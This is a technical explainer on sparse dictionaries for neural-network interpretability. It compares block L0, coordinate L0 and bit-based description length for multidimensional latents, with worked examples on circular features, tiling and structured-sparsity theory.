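# Measuring sparsity and description length when dictionary latents have several dimensions

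## Sparse dictionaries, L0, and what changes when a latent has several coordinates

A sparse dictionary is a large collection of vectors fitted to the internal activity of a neural network, so that a sum of a few of them approximates the network's state on any given input. Interpretability researchers use these dictionaries to break that state into parts a person can inspect one at a time. They usually compare dictionaries by how far the sum is from the true state and how many parts it uses, a count called L0. L0 is easy to interpret when each part is a single direction with a single strength. In 2026 several groups built dictionaries whose parts are planes or larger subspaces, each with several coordinates. L0 can then count either parts or coordinates, so the same sum has more than one L0, and the one a paper reports can determine which dictionary scores better.

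### Sparse autoencoders and the L0 plot

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at some layer for one token (a word or word fragment) or one image patch. Researchers studying language models mostly take activations from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. In the language model GPT-2 Small, this vector has d = 768 entries. Researchers suspect that networks represent far more than d features as overlapping directions, only a few of which matter on any one input, so they make their dictionaries much larger than d.

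A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation x into a code z, with one number for each latent, the dictionary's selectable unit. Most of those numbers are zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its latent's direction, or atom, and adds up the results:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ (plus a constant offset).

In the older design, the encoder ends in a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|. The penalty pushes coefficients towards zero, but it also shrinks those that should stay large. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) replaced the penalty with TopK selection, which keeps the k largest values in the code and zeroes the rest. L0, the number of nonzero coefficients, is then fixed in advance at k.

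They report error as normalised mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between x and x̂ divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and one means no improvement over predicting the mean. Other papers report R², which is one minus this value. The standard plot puts L0 on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical, with a point for each trained SAE, and the curve nearest the lower left is best. At 32,768 latents, the TopK curve was better than the ReLU curve and about as good as the curve for the "Gated" design.

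*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) explains that sparsity serves as a proxy for human judgements of clarity, which are slow to collect and not differentiable, so they can't be trained on directly. The proxy depends on a condition called independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several active latents together is roughly their individual explanations put side by side. If the condition holds, a reader can understand each active latent separately, and L0 is the number of explanations to read. If the reader also had to understand how pairs of latents interact, a dictionary of 24,576 latents would have about 302 million pairs, too many to study.

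The evidence for the proxy is decent but mixed. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) scored written explanations of latents by how well a language model could use them to detect when the latents were active. Ordinary TopK SAEs tended to score worse at k = 128 than at k = 32, but an SAE trained to work at every k up to 128 scored almost the same at both. Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 worsened explanations based on token patterns but improved the recovery of known features and the sparsity of a latent's downstream effects.

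The plot of L0 against error is harder to justify than the proxy. In toy experiments where the correct latents are known, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that at low L0 an SAE with exactly those latents reconstructs worse than one that blends correlated features, so the plot would rank the wrong dictionary first. Differences in width can also make the plot misleading. An infinitely wide dictionary with an atom for every possible activation has L0 = 1 and no error, but Gao and colleagues point out that it would be completely uninteresting. They also regard comparisons of error across different widths as unfair, because a wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck. So even when every latent is one direction, the plot is a rough guide, best used to compare dictionaries of equal width.

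### Block codes

Some features seem to need more than one direction. The days of the week, for instance, lie around a ring in a two-dimensional plane. A block dictionary gives such a feature its own latent. It groups the atoms into G blocks of b atoms each, and the atoms in a block switch on or off together. A flat dictionary has b = 1.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, build their version, SASA, in three steps.

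1. A linear encoder computes b numbers for every block: p_g = E_g x, where E_g is a b × d matrix.
2. A gate ranks the blocks by the norm ‖p_g‖, keeps the s largest with all their coordinates, and sets every other block to zero.
3. A linear decoder adds the contributions of the surviving blocks: x̂ = Σ D_g p_g, where the columns of D_g are the block's atoms.

Suppose three blocks of two coordinates have values (3, −4), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and s = 1. Their norms are 5, about 1.4 and 2, so the gate keeps the first block, and the reconstruction is three times its first atom minus four times its second. A flat TopK code with k = 2 on the same six numbers would keep the 3 and the 2, which belong to different blocks, and lose the −4.

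It matters that a block's coordinates can be negative. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses block-sparse featurizers that follow the same pattern on vision models. It leaves out the ReLU because nonnegative coordinates would confine a block to a cone. With two perpendicular atoms, that cone is a quarter of the plane, so three quarters of a ring centred on the origin would lie outside it.

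A block code records which features are present (selection) and where the activation lies within each of them (position). Fel and colleagues argue that one penalty should not govern both, since only a few features should be present, but there is no reason for the coordinates within a present feature to be mostly zero. In a block that holds the weekdays, a large norm means that some weekday is present, and the direction of the coordinate vector, which a flat latent lacks, distinguishes Tuesday from Friday.

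The support of a code is the set of latents active on an input. When each latent is a block of b coordinates, there are two ways to measure the size of a code. Block L0, written ‖z‖₂,₀, counts the blocks with nonzero norm. Coordinate L0 counts the nonzero coefficients, and is at most s times b when s blocks are active.

Coordinate L0 depends on the choice of axes within a block. For example, a block with two perpendicular unit atoms might have coordinates (3, 4). Rotating the atoms within their plane until one points along the block's contribution changes the coordinates to (5, 0). The number of nonzero coefficients drops from two to one, even though the block, the plane and the reconstruction are unchanged. The norm is 5 in both cases, so block L0 does not change. Since nothing in training favors one set of axes over another, Fel and colleagues treat the subspace itself as the unit, not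 any basis for it.

In practice, a linear encoder almost never outputs an exact zero, so coordinate L0 equals its maximum of s·b whatever the features look like. A feature that varies along one direction still adds six to the count if it is stored in a block of six. TopK SAEs have a related problem. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that using a fixed k amounts to assuming that every concept has the same dimensionality. Using a fixed b makes the same assumption for blocks.

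### Twenty or 120

The GPT-2 configuration of Dalili and Mahdavi makes a convenient running example. They trained it on layer-7 activations of GPT-2 Small from 300 million tokens of web text, with G = 4,096 blocks of b = 6 coordinates and s = 20 blocks active per token. That gives 24,576 atoms. Its block L0 is 20 and its coordinate L0 is 120. Here it stands beside flat dictionaries with the same number of atoms, matched to it in either way:

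| | Block dictionary | Flat, L0 = 20 | Flat, L0 = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 24,576 | 24,576 | 24,576 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 24,576 | 24,576 |
| Active latents per token | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Coefficients per token | 120 | 20 | 120 |

Matching the two codes at 20 active latents favours the block code, because it describes the activation with 120 numbers and the flat code uses only 20. The flat reconstruction lies in a subspace of at most 20 of the 768 dimensions, while the block reconstruction can range over 120. A lower error for the block code would therefore be weak evidence that the network's features are multidimensional. The problem gets worse as the block size b grows. With b = 768, a single block reconstructs every activation perfectly at a block L0 of 1. An infinitely wide dictionary can do the same by having many latents instead of one large one.

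Matching on 120 biases the error comparison in the opposite direction, toward the flat code. The flat code may combine any 120 atoms, whereas the block code must use 20 fixed groups of six. A flat code over the same atoms can reproduce any block code's reconstruction by using the same coefficients, so its lowest possible error is never higher. This requires the flat code to allow signed coefficients. If they must be nonnegative, the dictionary has to contain each atom and its opposite, 49,152 in all. In either case, a trained encoder may miss the best code. Fel and colleagues raise the same objection to comparing blocks with SAEs on reconstruction, because the SAE is less constrained.

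Comparing a reader's workload is also difficult, because a six-dimensional subspace is harder to read than a direction, and nobody has established how much harder. At matched coordinates, the reader has 120 active latents to look up in the flat dictionary and 20 in the block dictionary. Counting a block as one item assumes that the extra coordinates add no work, while counting it as six assumes that grouping them doesn't help.

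Dalili and Mahdavi matched on 120 and counted width in atoms for every model. This is the stricter choice for a block-based method, at least for reconstruction. But reconstruction error alone cannot show whether it was the right choice. In the sweeps by Fel and colleagues, reconstruction improved with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks, so the largest configuration always has the lowest error.

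### Counting in bits

We can measure how many bits it takes to send an activation using the dictionary, instead of counting latents or coefficients. Choosing a latent and stating a coefficient both take bits, so we can measure both kinds of information in a block code in the same unit.

The sender first transmits the support, which is the set of s active latents out of G. There are C(G, s) = G!/(s!(G − s)!) possible supports, so if the sender and receiver number them in the same order, transmitting the number takes log₂ C(G, s) bits. Choosing 2 blocks out of 8 allows 28 supports and takes 4.8 bits. If each block has two atoms and the sender must instead pick 4 separate atoms out of 16, there are 1,820 supports and the number takes 10.8 bits.

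That numbering treats all supports as equally likely. When some events are more common than others, giving the common ones shorter codewords reduces the average length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) restates the classical result that any probability distribution Q yields a code that uses −log₂ Q(x) bits for outcome x and is optimal to within one bit. If the probabilities are correct, the average length is the entropy, H = −Σ p·log₂ p. Reporting whether a latent is active takes 1 bit per token if it is active on half of all tokens, and about 0.08 bits per token if it is active on 1% of them.

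The receiver also needs the dictionary. A two-part code sends a hypothesis and then the data encoded using that hypothesis, for a total of L(H) + L(D|H) bits. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' scheme for SAEs, the decoder is the hypothesis and the codes of the individual activations are the data. The decoder is sent only once, so it adds fewer bits per token as the dataset grows. In the running example, it contains 24,576 × 768, or about 18.9 million, numbers. At an assumed 16 bits per number, spread over the 300 million training tokens, the decoder adds roughly 1 bit per token.

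Under the minimum description length principle, which goes back to Jorma Rissanen's work in 1978, the modeller picks the hypothesis that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe both the hypothesis and the data encoded with its help. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with curve fitting. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to encode, while a polynomial through every point leaves no errors but needs as many coefficients as there are points. The total is smallest for a polynomial between these extremes. Grünwald also warns that the same hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another, so description length depends on the chosen coding scheme. Two papers that both report "bits" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

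Finally, coefficients are real numbers, and an exact real number would take infinitely many bits. The sender therefore settles on a distortion, the mean squared error the receiver will tolerate. For a Gaussian coefficient the minimum cost is

½·log₂(variance/distortion) bits,

or zero once the variance is no larger than the distortion. A coefficient with 16 times the variance of the permitted error costs 2 bits. The formula is a limit for long messages, and real coefficients are seldom Gaussian, though for a given variance no other distribution costs more.

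Fel and colleagues apply this rate to a block's variances along its principal axes, the uncorrelated directions in which its code varies, so rotating the atoms does not change the result. Consider a block of six perpendicular unit atoms with variances of 16, 4, 1, ¼, ¼ and ¼ along those axes and a permitted distortion of 1 per axis. Coordinate L0 is six and block L0 is one. The Gaussian rate is 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3 bits, because the four axes whose variance does not exceed the permitted distortion add no bits.

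## One circular feature coded as many directions, as a plane, and as an angle

Suppose a feature takes values on a circle of radius 1, centered on the origin of a plane in activation space, as an idealized weekday ring would. A sender must transmit one value so that the receiver's reconstruction lies within 0.05 of it. This worst-case limit is easier to work out by hand than a mean squared error. The receiver already knows that the feature is present, so the message only has to give the position on the circle, not identify the feature among thousands.

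### Three codes for one circle

A flat dictionary can cover the circle with lines through the origin, where each line is one atom with a signed coefficient. With N evenly spaced lines, every point on the circle lies within an angle of π/(2N) of some line, and so within a distance of sin(π/(2N)). That distance is 0.0506 for 31 lines and 0.0491 for 32, so the dictionary needs 32 lines to meet the limit. The best coefficient always has a magnitude between 0.998 and 1, so the sender can fix the magnitude at 1 and still meet the limit. The message then takes 6 bits, with 5 for the line and 1 for the sign. If coefficients cannot be negative, the dictionary needs 64 atoms, and the message still takes 6 bits.

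Researchers call this tiling, meaning that many latents share one continuous feature and each is active on a small part of it. Here each line covers two opposite arcs of 5.6 degrees.

A latent can instead store the plane as two perpendicular atoms, with the rule that an angle θ stands for the point (cos θ, sin θ). Rounding θ to one of 64 evenly spaced values meets the limit and takes 6 bits. The 64 points can be the same points that the 32 lines reach with coefficients of 1 and −1, so a tiled message and an angle message carry the same information.

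A block with two coordinates uses the same two atoms but doesn't restrict the coordinates to a circle. If the sender rounds each coordinate separately, the plane is divided into square cells. The corner of a cell with side a is a/√2 from its center, so keeping the error within 0.05 requires a to be at most 0.0707, and the range from −1 to 1 takes 29 steps. That makes 29 × 29 = 841 cells, or 9.7 bits on average when many messages are coded together. The circle passes through only 112 of these cells, and a coder with a list of them needs about 6.8 bits, so most of the extra bits come from ignoring the feature's shape.

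L0 distinguishes these codes poorly. All three activate one latent. Coordinate L0 is 2 for the plane but 1 for both the tiled lines and the angle, so it is the same for a dictionary of 32 narrow latents as for a single latent that holds the whole circle. Bits per message don't distinguish those two either, since both take 6 bits.

The dictionaries differ in size because tiling stores 32 atoms and the angle code stores 2. With 768 entries per atom and 16 bits per entry, tiling takes about 393,000 bits and the angle code about 25,000. Spread over the 300 million tokens of the GPT-2 example, the difference is about 0.001 bits per token, too small to affect any comparison. The difference is larger if circles are common, since a thousand of them would add 1.3 bits per token with tiling and 0.08 with the angle code. For a rare circle, the atoms can also take more bits than the messages. A feature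 present on one token in 100,000 occurs 3,000 times in that dataset and needs 18,000 bits of position, less than a twentieth of what its 32 atoms take.

### Letting the radius vary

Real features may also vary in strength. Let the radius range from 0.5 to 2, and keep the limit at 0.05.

Tiling now needs more atoms and longer messages. Neighboring lines are farther apart at radius 2 than at radius 1, so the dictionary needs about twice as many lines. The coefficient must also encode the radius, and rounding it uses part of the permitted error, so the dictionary needs still more lines. Splitting the error evenly between direction and radius gives 89 lines and 22 coefficient sizes, for log₂(89 × 2 × 22) = 11.9 bits. The angle code needs the radius as a second coordinate, and its 178 angles and 22 radii also take 11.9 bits. The plane keeps its two coordinates but needs a larger grid of 57 × 57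 cells, which takes 11.7 bits. About 2,500 of those cells overlap the ring-shaped region, so a coder that skips the others needs 11.3 bits.

| | Tiled lines | Angle | Plane, whole grid | Plane, occupied cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms, radius 1 | 32 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coordinate L0, radius 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bits, radius 1 | 6 | 6 | 9.7 | 6.8 |
| Atoms, radius 0.5 to 2 | 89 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coordinate L0, radius 0.5 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
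| Bits, radius 0.5 to 2 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.7 | 11.3 |

The plane code was the longest and is now the shortest, though by less than a bit. At a fixed radius the feature has only one degree of freedom in a two-dimensional plane, so most of the grid is empty, but it fills most of the grid once the radius varies. The coordinate L0 of the tiled code is still 1, even though its messages are nearly twice as long.

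### How many atoms tiling needs in higher dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi generalize the line count. Take a feature that spans m dimensions, and consider its values at one distance t from the origin. How many atoms N must a dictionary hold so that each value lies within ε of the span of at most k atoms? If k is at least m, then m atoms suffice and the error is zero. If k is smaller than m, they prove that

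N ≥ C·(t/ε)^((m − k)/k),

where C does not depend on ε. The proof assumes that the feature is locally rich. Somewhere in its subspace, its values at distance t must fill an entire cap of directions, meaning every direction within some angle ρ of a central one, and ε must be less than t·sin ρ.

The argument compares areas. Any k atoms span a subspace, and the directions close enough to it form a band on the sphere whose area shrinks in proportion to (ε/t)^(m−k). A dictionary of N atoms gives at most k·N^k such bands. Together they must cover the cap, so N^k must grow at least as fast as (t/ε)^(m−k), and taking the k-th root gives the bound.

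For the circle, m = 2 and k = 1, so the exponent is 1. Halving the permitted error to 0.025 raises the number of lines from 32 to 63. For a feature that fills six dimensions, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 when one atom may be active, by 4 when two may be, and by 2 when three may be.

If one of these large dictionaries attained the bound, naming k of its atoms would take about k·log₂ N = (m − k)·log₂(t/ε) bits, and the k coefficients would take roughly log₂(t/ε) bits each. The total is about m·log₂(t/ε) bits for any k, the same as for m plane coordinates. So tiling and coordinates would need nearly the same number of bits in higher dimensions, as they do on the circle, while the gap in dictionary size widens quickly.

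The richness assumption excludes many plausible features. A curve that winds through three or more dimensions violates it, because a curve covers no area on a sphere. The number of lines needed to tile the curve grows only in proportion to 1/ε, as it does for the circle, however many dimensions the curve spans.

Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to inputs with several active features, but the extension is of little use at realistic settings. In the extension, k counts every atom active on the input, so at an L0 of 120 the bound would apply only to a feature with more than 120 dimensions. The extension also adds interference from the other features to ε. With 20 active features, this interference already reaches about half of t at the largest overlap between subspaces that the theorem permits.

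Dalili and Mahdavi tested this more directly on synthetic activations, each the sum of four features out of 256 plus a little noise. The features had 1 to 16 dimensions and lay in known subspaces of a 768-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms on about 12 million of these activations, then counted the atoms that carried 90% of the squared contribution within each feature's subspace. The 16-dimensional features used 31.8 atoms at an L0 of 64 and 646.8 at an L0 of 32. Features with 4, 8 or 12 dimensions used about two atoms per dimension at both settings, as nonnegative coefficients would require, because each end of an axis needs its own atom.

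The jump fits the idea that features split when there are too few active atoms, but the 647 atoms were not a successful tiling. Explained variance within the 16-dimensional subspaces fell from 92.6% to 47.1%, so the code used hundreds of atoms and still missed about half of the variance. The bound also doesn't predict which features will be reconstructed poorly. An L0 of 32 leaves an average of eight atoms for each of the four features, which is too few for 12 dimensions as well. Yet explained variance for 12-dimensional features stayed at 94.3%, so the shortage affected almost only the largest features.

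A block dictionary with the same 32 coordinates, grouped into blocks of eight, captured the 16-dimensional subspaces with 2.1 blocks on average and explained 83.0% of the variance in those subspaces. It reconstructed features of 1, 4 and 12 dimensions less accurately than the SAE did.

### Capture and tiling in trained SAEs

Scarcity cannot fully explain tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi also trained SAEs with 256 atoms on a single noisy circle. Their TopK SAE kept four atoms active per input, more than enough to represent a plane, but its latents still responded to separate stretches of the circle.

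An SAE that penalizes the sum of coefficients can lower its loss by using extra directions within the plane. Two perpendicular atoms need coefficients of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41, to reach the point on the unit circle halfway between them, while an atom pointing straight at it needs only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding almost any extra direction within the subspace lowers the penalized loss, as long as the penalty is not too large and the codes are optimal. They note that the result does not cover TopK training, so neither it nor the covering bound explains the TopK SAE's behavior on the circle.

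In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study capture, their term for the alternative to tiling. A manifold here is the curve or surface on which a feature's values lie. An SAE captures a manifold if one fixed set of atoms, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, reconstructs every point on it. For a circle, the same two atoms reconstruct every point.

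They prove that capture follows if the dictionary is already suitable. Suppose the manifold spans a k-dimensional subspace, k of the atoms span exactly that subspace, the cosine between any two atoms in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, and the SAE reconstructs the manifold with small error. Then an idealized sparse coder that picks atoms from this dictionary one at a time captures the manifold with an error of the same order.

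The cosine condition rules out tiling from the start. For a circle the limit is 1/3, so any two lines must be more than 70 degrees apart, but adjacent lines in the 32-line tiling are only 5.6 degrees apart. The theorem therefore does not establish whether training produces a suitable dictionary or whether an ordinary SAE encoder would use it properly.

Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark of 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. Each input was a sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms at values of k from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they selected the few atoms whose directions explained most of its contribution, zeroed the rest of the code, and measured how much of the contribution remained. This score peaked near k = 4. At low k, unrelated atoms each covered a piece of the manifold, which they call shattering.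 At high k, many redundant atoms were active at each point, which they call dilution.

A peak at k = 4 is surprisingly low, because the manifolds span about 2.6 dimensions on average and a full basis for four of them takes ten or eleven atoms. So even at the peak, the SAE's four active atoms cannot include a complete basis for every manifold. In a separate analysis of which atoms are active together, the atoms grouped most cleanly by manifold at k of roughly 8 to 16, which is closer to what we would expect from the theorem.

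The same group trained five SAE designs on layer-19 activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B and examined features such as colors, temperatures, weekdays and years. The variance recovered kept rising as they selected more atoms, even when the atoms well outnumbered the dimensions each manifold spans, so they place these SAEs in the dilution regime. Reaching every direction in k dimensions with nonnegative coefficients takes at least k + 1 atoms, which could explain a small excess of atoms over dimensions but not a large one.

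The latents for years show that fragmentation can be systematic. Most of the SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit of the year, each active once per decade, and others that tracked the decade. Ten digit latents and twenty decade latents could distinguish 200 years with two active at a time. No single latent of this kind shows that years form a continuous curve, but the code uses fewer latents than one per year.

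Tiling also makes individual latents somewhat arbitrary. Rotating all 32 lines by two degrees changes the atoms but leaves the circle equally well covered. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs, the decoder directions matched only weakly, but the codes for points on a given manifold matched strongly.

### Reading scaling curves

Wider SAEs reconstruct better, and their loss tends to fall as a power of the number of latents. But the added latents may not all represent newly discovered features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model how latents could instead tile a feature manifold the SAE has already found.

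In the model, each added latent goes wherever it reduces the loss most, either to a feature that has no latent yet or to a finer tiling of a feature that already has some. The i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and n latents reduce a feature's loss to n^−β. When β is small, finer tiling keeps reducing the loss slowly as latents are added. If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width N, and the loss falls as N^−α. If β is smaller than α, that number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as N^−β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, ten times as many latents would give about 5.4 times as many features at least one latent.

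The loss follows a power law whether extra latents represent new features or subdivide old ones, so you cannot tell which is happening from a straight line on a log-log plot. A single feature can cause this problem, as in a simulation where tiling lowered the loss only for the most common feature and a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features. The model assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces, but real SAEs violate both assumptions.

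Whether tiling lowers the loss depends on the feature's geometry. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with a coefficient penalty on points from a unit circle, and the loss kept falling until the dictionary had dozens of latents. When the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs did not tile and the loss leveled off early. They consider this arguably their most important observation, because real features may well vary in strength.

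The bit counts don't explain the change, since tiling took about as many bits as the other codes once the radius varied. The encoder may be the cause. A ReLU latent is active wherever the input's component along its direction exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.49 selects an arc of 23 degrees at radius 0.5 but 152 degrees at radius 2, so one latent cannot select a narrow wedge at every radius. TopK selection ranks latents against each other, and ignoring any offsets, scaling the input doesn't change the ranking. TopK SAEs might therefore keep tiling where ReLU SAEs stop. The weekday maps of Bhalla and colleagues are consistent with this. In those maps, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, and SAEs with a coefficient penalty divided it along linear boundaries.

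Michaud and colleagues leave open whether tiling uses up many latents in practice, because they know neither α nor β for real networks. Published SAEs show some evidence of moderate redundancy. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar decoder directions into clusters and divided the number of latents in each cluster by the number of dimensions that held 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for a GPT-2 SAE and 1.67 for a Mistral-7B SAE, far below the 16 latents per dimension in the 32-line tiling. But a single heavily tiled feature would barely affect the median, and one such feature took up most of the latents in the simulation.

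## Counting the bits needed to name active groups: structured-sparsity theory

The circle example omitted the part of the message that identifies the active latents. That part takes many bits when the dictionary has thousands of latents. In the late 2000s, statisticians worked out how to count these bits while studying regression problems in which most coefficients are zero and the nonzero ones come in groups. They replaced L0 with a measure that includes the bits needed to identify the support, the set of nonzero coefficients.

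### Coding complexity

Huang, Zhang and Metaxas (2009), in *Learning with Structured Sparsity*, consider p unknown coefficients β and n noisy measurements y = Xβ + noise, where X is a known n × p matrix. Ordinary sparse regression limits the number of nonzero coefficients. They limit the coding complexity of the support F instead:

c(F) = |F| + cl(F).

Here |F| is the number of coefficients in the support (coordinate L0, for a dictionary), and cl(F) is the number of bits a chosen code uses to name the support. The |F| term accounts for the coefficients' values, which take a number of bits proportional to |F| at a fixed precision.

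The code cannot give every support a short name. The lengths must satisfy the Kraft condition,

Σ 2^(−cl(F)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all nonempty supports. A code can meet this condition exactly when no codeword needs to be the beginning of another, so that the receiver knows where each one ends. The condition works like a budget. A support with a 3-bit name uses an eighth of it, so shorter names for some supports mean longer names for others. We can also read 2^(−cl(F)) as the probability that the modeler assigns to F before seeing any data.

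In group sparsity, the coefficients are divided into m separate groups, and only unions of whole groups are allowed as supports. Naming one group takes log₂ m bits. Huang and colleagues add one more bit per group so that a message can list any number of them, which brings each name to log₂(2m) bits. The m single-group messages then contribute m × 1/(2m) = 1/2 to the Kraft sum, the total of 2^(−length) over all messages. Lists of two groups contribute 1/4, lists of three contribute 1/8, and the total never exceeds 1. A support made of g groups therefore takes g·log₂(2m) bits, and any support that splits a group has infinite length. If each of the p coefficients is its own group, the same code takes k·log₂(2p) bits for k coefficients.

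With s active blocks of b coordinates out of G, the two complexities are

- block code: sb + s·log₂(2G)
- flat code over the same atoms: sb + sb·log₂(2Gb).

The first term is the same in both, and it removes the advantage that block L0 gives to very large blocks. A single block of 768 coordinates has a block L0 of 1 but a coding complexity of 769.

Huang and colleagues took the idea from the minimum description length principle but avoid that name because their penalty differs from the standard one. Their theory needs c(F) to be right only up to a constant factor, so one unit per coefficient is enough. That unit isn't the length of a message that would reproduce a coefficient to a stated accuracy.

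### Fewer allowed supports, fewer measurements

Coding complexity determines how many measurements are enough to recover the coefficients. Suppose the entries of X are independent standard Gaussians. Huang and colleagues prove that if

n ≥ (8/δ²)·[c·ln(1 + 8/δ) + ln 3 + t],

then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), X preserves the length of every coefficient vector of complexity at most c, to within a factor of 1 ± δ and after division by √n.

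Recovery follows because the difference between two vectors of complexity c has complexity at most 2c under the codes above. If X preserves the lengths of all such differences, no two candidates can produce the same measurements, so noiseless measurements determine β. The number of measurements needed is on the order of c(β), compared with k·ln p for standard sparsity. With noise, the bound on the squared error also grows in proportion to the complexity.

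Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, reach a similar result by counting supports directly. Compressive sensing is the recovery of a sparse signal from a small number of random linear measurements. They define a structured sparsity model as a list of m allowed supports with K coefficients each, and use a bound by Blumensath and Davies in which the number of measurements grows with

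ln(2m) + K·ln(12/δ).

The first term is the requirement for finding the right support, and the second is the requirement for determining the values on it. For a block code, m is C(G, s) and K is sb, so the total requirement is of order sb + s·log(G/s), compared with sb·log(G/s) if any sb coefficients may be active.

In one example, a signal of 4,096 entries has six active blocks of 64 entries each. There are about 75 million ways to choose 6 blocks out of 64, so naming the active blocks takes about 26 bits. Naming an arbitrary set of 384 entries would take about 1,833. From 960 random measurements, a standard greedy algorithm recovered spurious entries and shrank the true ones, while the same algorithm restricted to whole blocks recovered the signal well.

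The advantage is smaller when blocks are small. For the GPT-2 example, with 20 of 4,096 six-coordinate blocks active, the term for finding the support, ln m, is 124 for the block code and 755 for a flat code with 120 of the 24,576 atoms active. At δ = 0.1 the second term is 574 for both. The totals are about 699 and 1,330, so the block code reduces the bound on measurements by roughly half, even though it reduces ln m by five sixths.

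An SAE's encoder has to solve a related problem, inferring 24,576 coefficients from an activation of 768 numbers. The theorems don't establish how well it can do this. A trained decoder is not a random matrix, and the encoder applies a single linear map followed by selection, while the theorems assume a search over allowed supports. The constants are also too large to give a guarantee at this size. The block code in the example has a complexity of 120 + 20 × 13 = 380, and even with δ close to 1, the bound of Huang and colleagues requires more than 13,000 measurements to guarantee unique recovery. The bound is only a sufficient condition, so recovery from 768 numbers may still be possible. The theory gives a reason to expect grouped supports to be easier to infer, but doesn't provide an estimate of how much easier.

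### Charging for a group, its members and their coefficients

The group code above is all-or-nothing, which is wasteful if only a few members of a group are needed. Dhillon, Foster and Ungar (2011), in *Minimum Description Length Penalization for Group and Multi-Task Sparse Learning*, charge for the group and its members separately. They select features for regression by minimizing a two-part description length, with the regression model as the hypothesis. If k members of a group of h enter the model, the model's cost rises by

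log₂(number of groups) + [log* k + c_h + log₂ C(h, k)] + 2k.

The first term is the number of bits needed to name the group. The bracketed terms are the bits needed to encode the number of members and then identify them. Here log* k is log₂ k + log₂ log₂ k + …, continued while the terms are positive, and c_h is a constant of about 1 that makes the lengths satisfy the Kraft condition. The last term allows 2 bits per coefficient.

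Those 2 bits suit the method's purpose, which is to choose features. The scheme measures a coefficient in standard errors, and the borderline features lie roughly 2 to 4 standard errors from zero. Using so few bits also lets in features that improve prediction only slightly. For reconstructing activations, the right number of bits depends on the permitted distortion, so there is no general reason to fix it at 2.

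Dhillon and colleagues compare three codes in a version of the problem with 20 prediction tasks and 2,000 candidate features. Each feature is a group, and its members are its 20 possible uses, one per task. The table gives the number of bits needed to encode one feature and its coefficients.

| Tasks that use the feature | Group, then members | All-or-nothing | Named again for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
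| 1 | 18.4 | 51.0 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 39.8 | 51.0 | 64.8 |
| 20 | 59.7 | 51.0 | 259.3 |

Each code uses the fewest bits for the pattern it assumes. The code that names the group and then its members is never the shortest at the extremes, but it is never much longer than the shortest.

We can apply the same formula to a block of six coordinates. Naming one of 4,096 blocks takes 12 bits, and an all-or-nothing code spends another 12 on the six coefficients, for a total of 24. Coding only the coordinates in use takes a total of 17.6 bits for one coordinate, 21.9 for two and 25.5 for three, so it saves bits only when a block uses one or two. It also requires rotating the block's atoms first, because on arbitrary axes even a one-dimensional feature usually has six nonzero coordinates.

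Dhillon and colleagues also propose a faster scheme, "switch" coding, which adds features one at a time. Naming a feature's group takes 1 + log₂(number of groups) bits if the group is new, but only 1 + log₂ Q bits if it is one of the Q groups already in the model. Each feature also requires bits for its position within the group and 2 bits for its coefficient. Later members of a group therefore take fewer bits to encode, and the model doesn't have to include the whole group.

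One synthetic test had 1,000 features in four groups, with all seven useful features in one group of 12. Switch coding found 6.8 of the seven on average, while a code that ignored the groups found 4.4.

### The support bits of the GPT-2 example

The table shows how many bits different codes take to name the support of one token in the GPT-2 example, leaving out all coefficients.

| Code | Bits |
|---|---|
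| List of 120 atoms, k·log₂(2p) | 1,870 |
| Number of the set among all sets of 120 atoms | 1,089 |
| Switch coding, atom by atom | 976 |
| List of 20 blocks, g·log₂(2m) | 260 |
| Number of the set among all sets of 20 blocks | 179 |

The lists are longer than the numbered sets because they also encode an order, which the receiver doesn't need. For 120 atoms, the order takes 660 bits, and the extra bit per atom adds another 120. Numbering the sets works only if the receiver knows in advance how many latents are active, which TopK selection guarantees. Switch coding does poorly here because it also encodes an order and specifies each member of a block separately.

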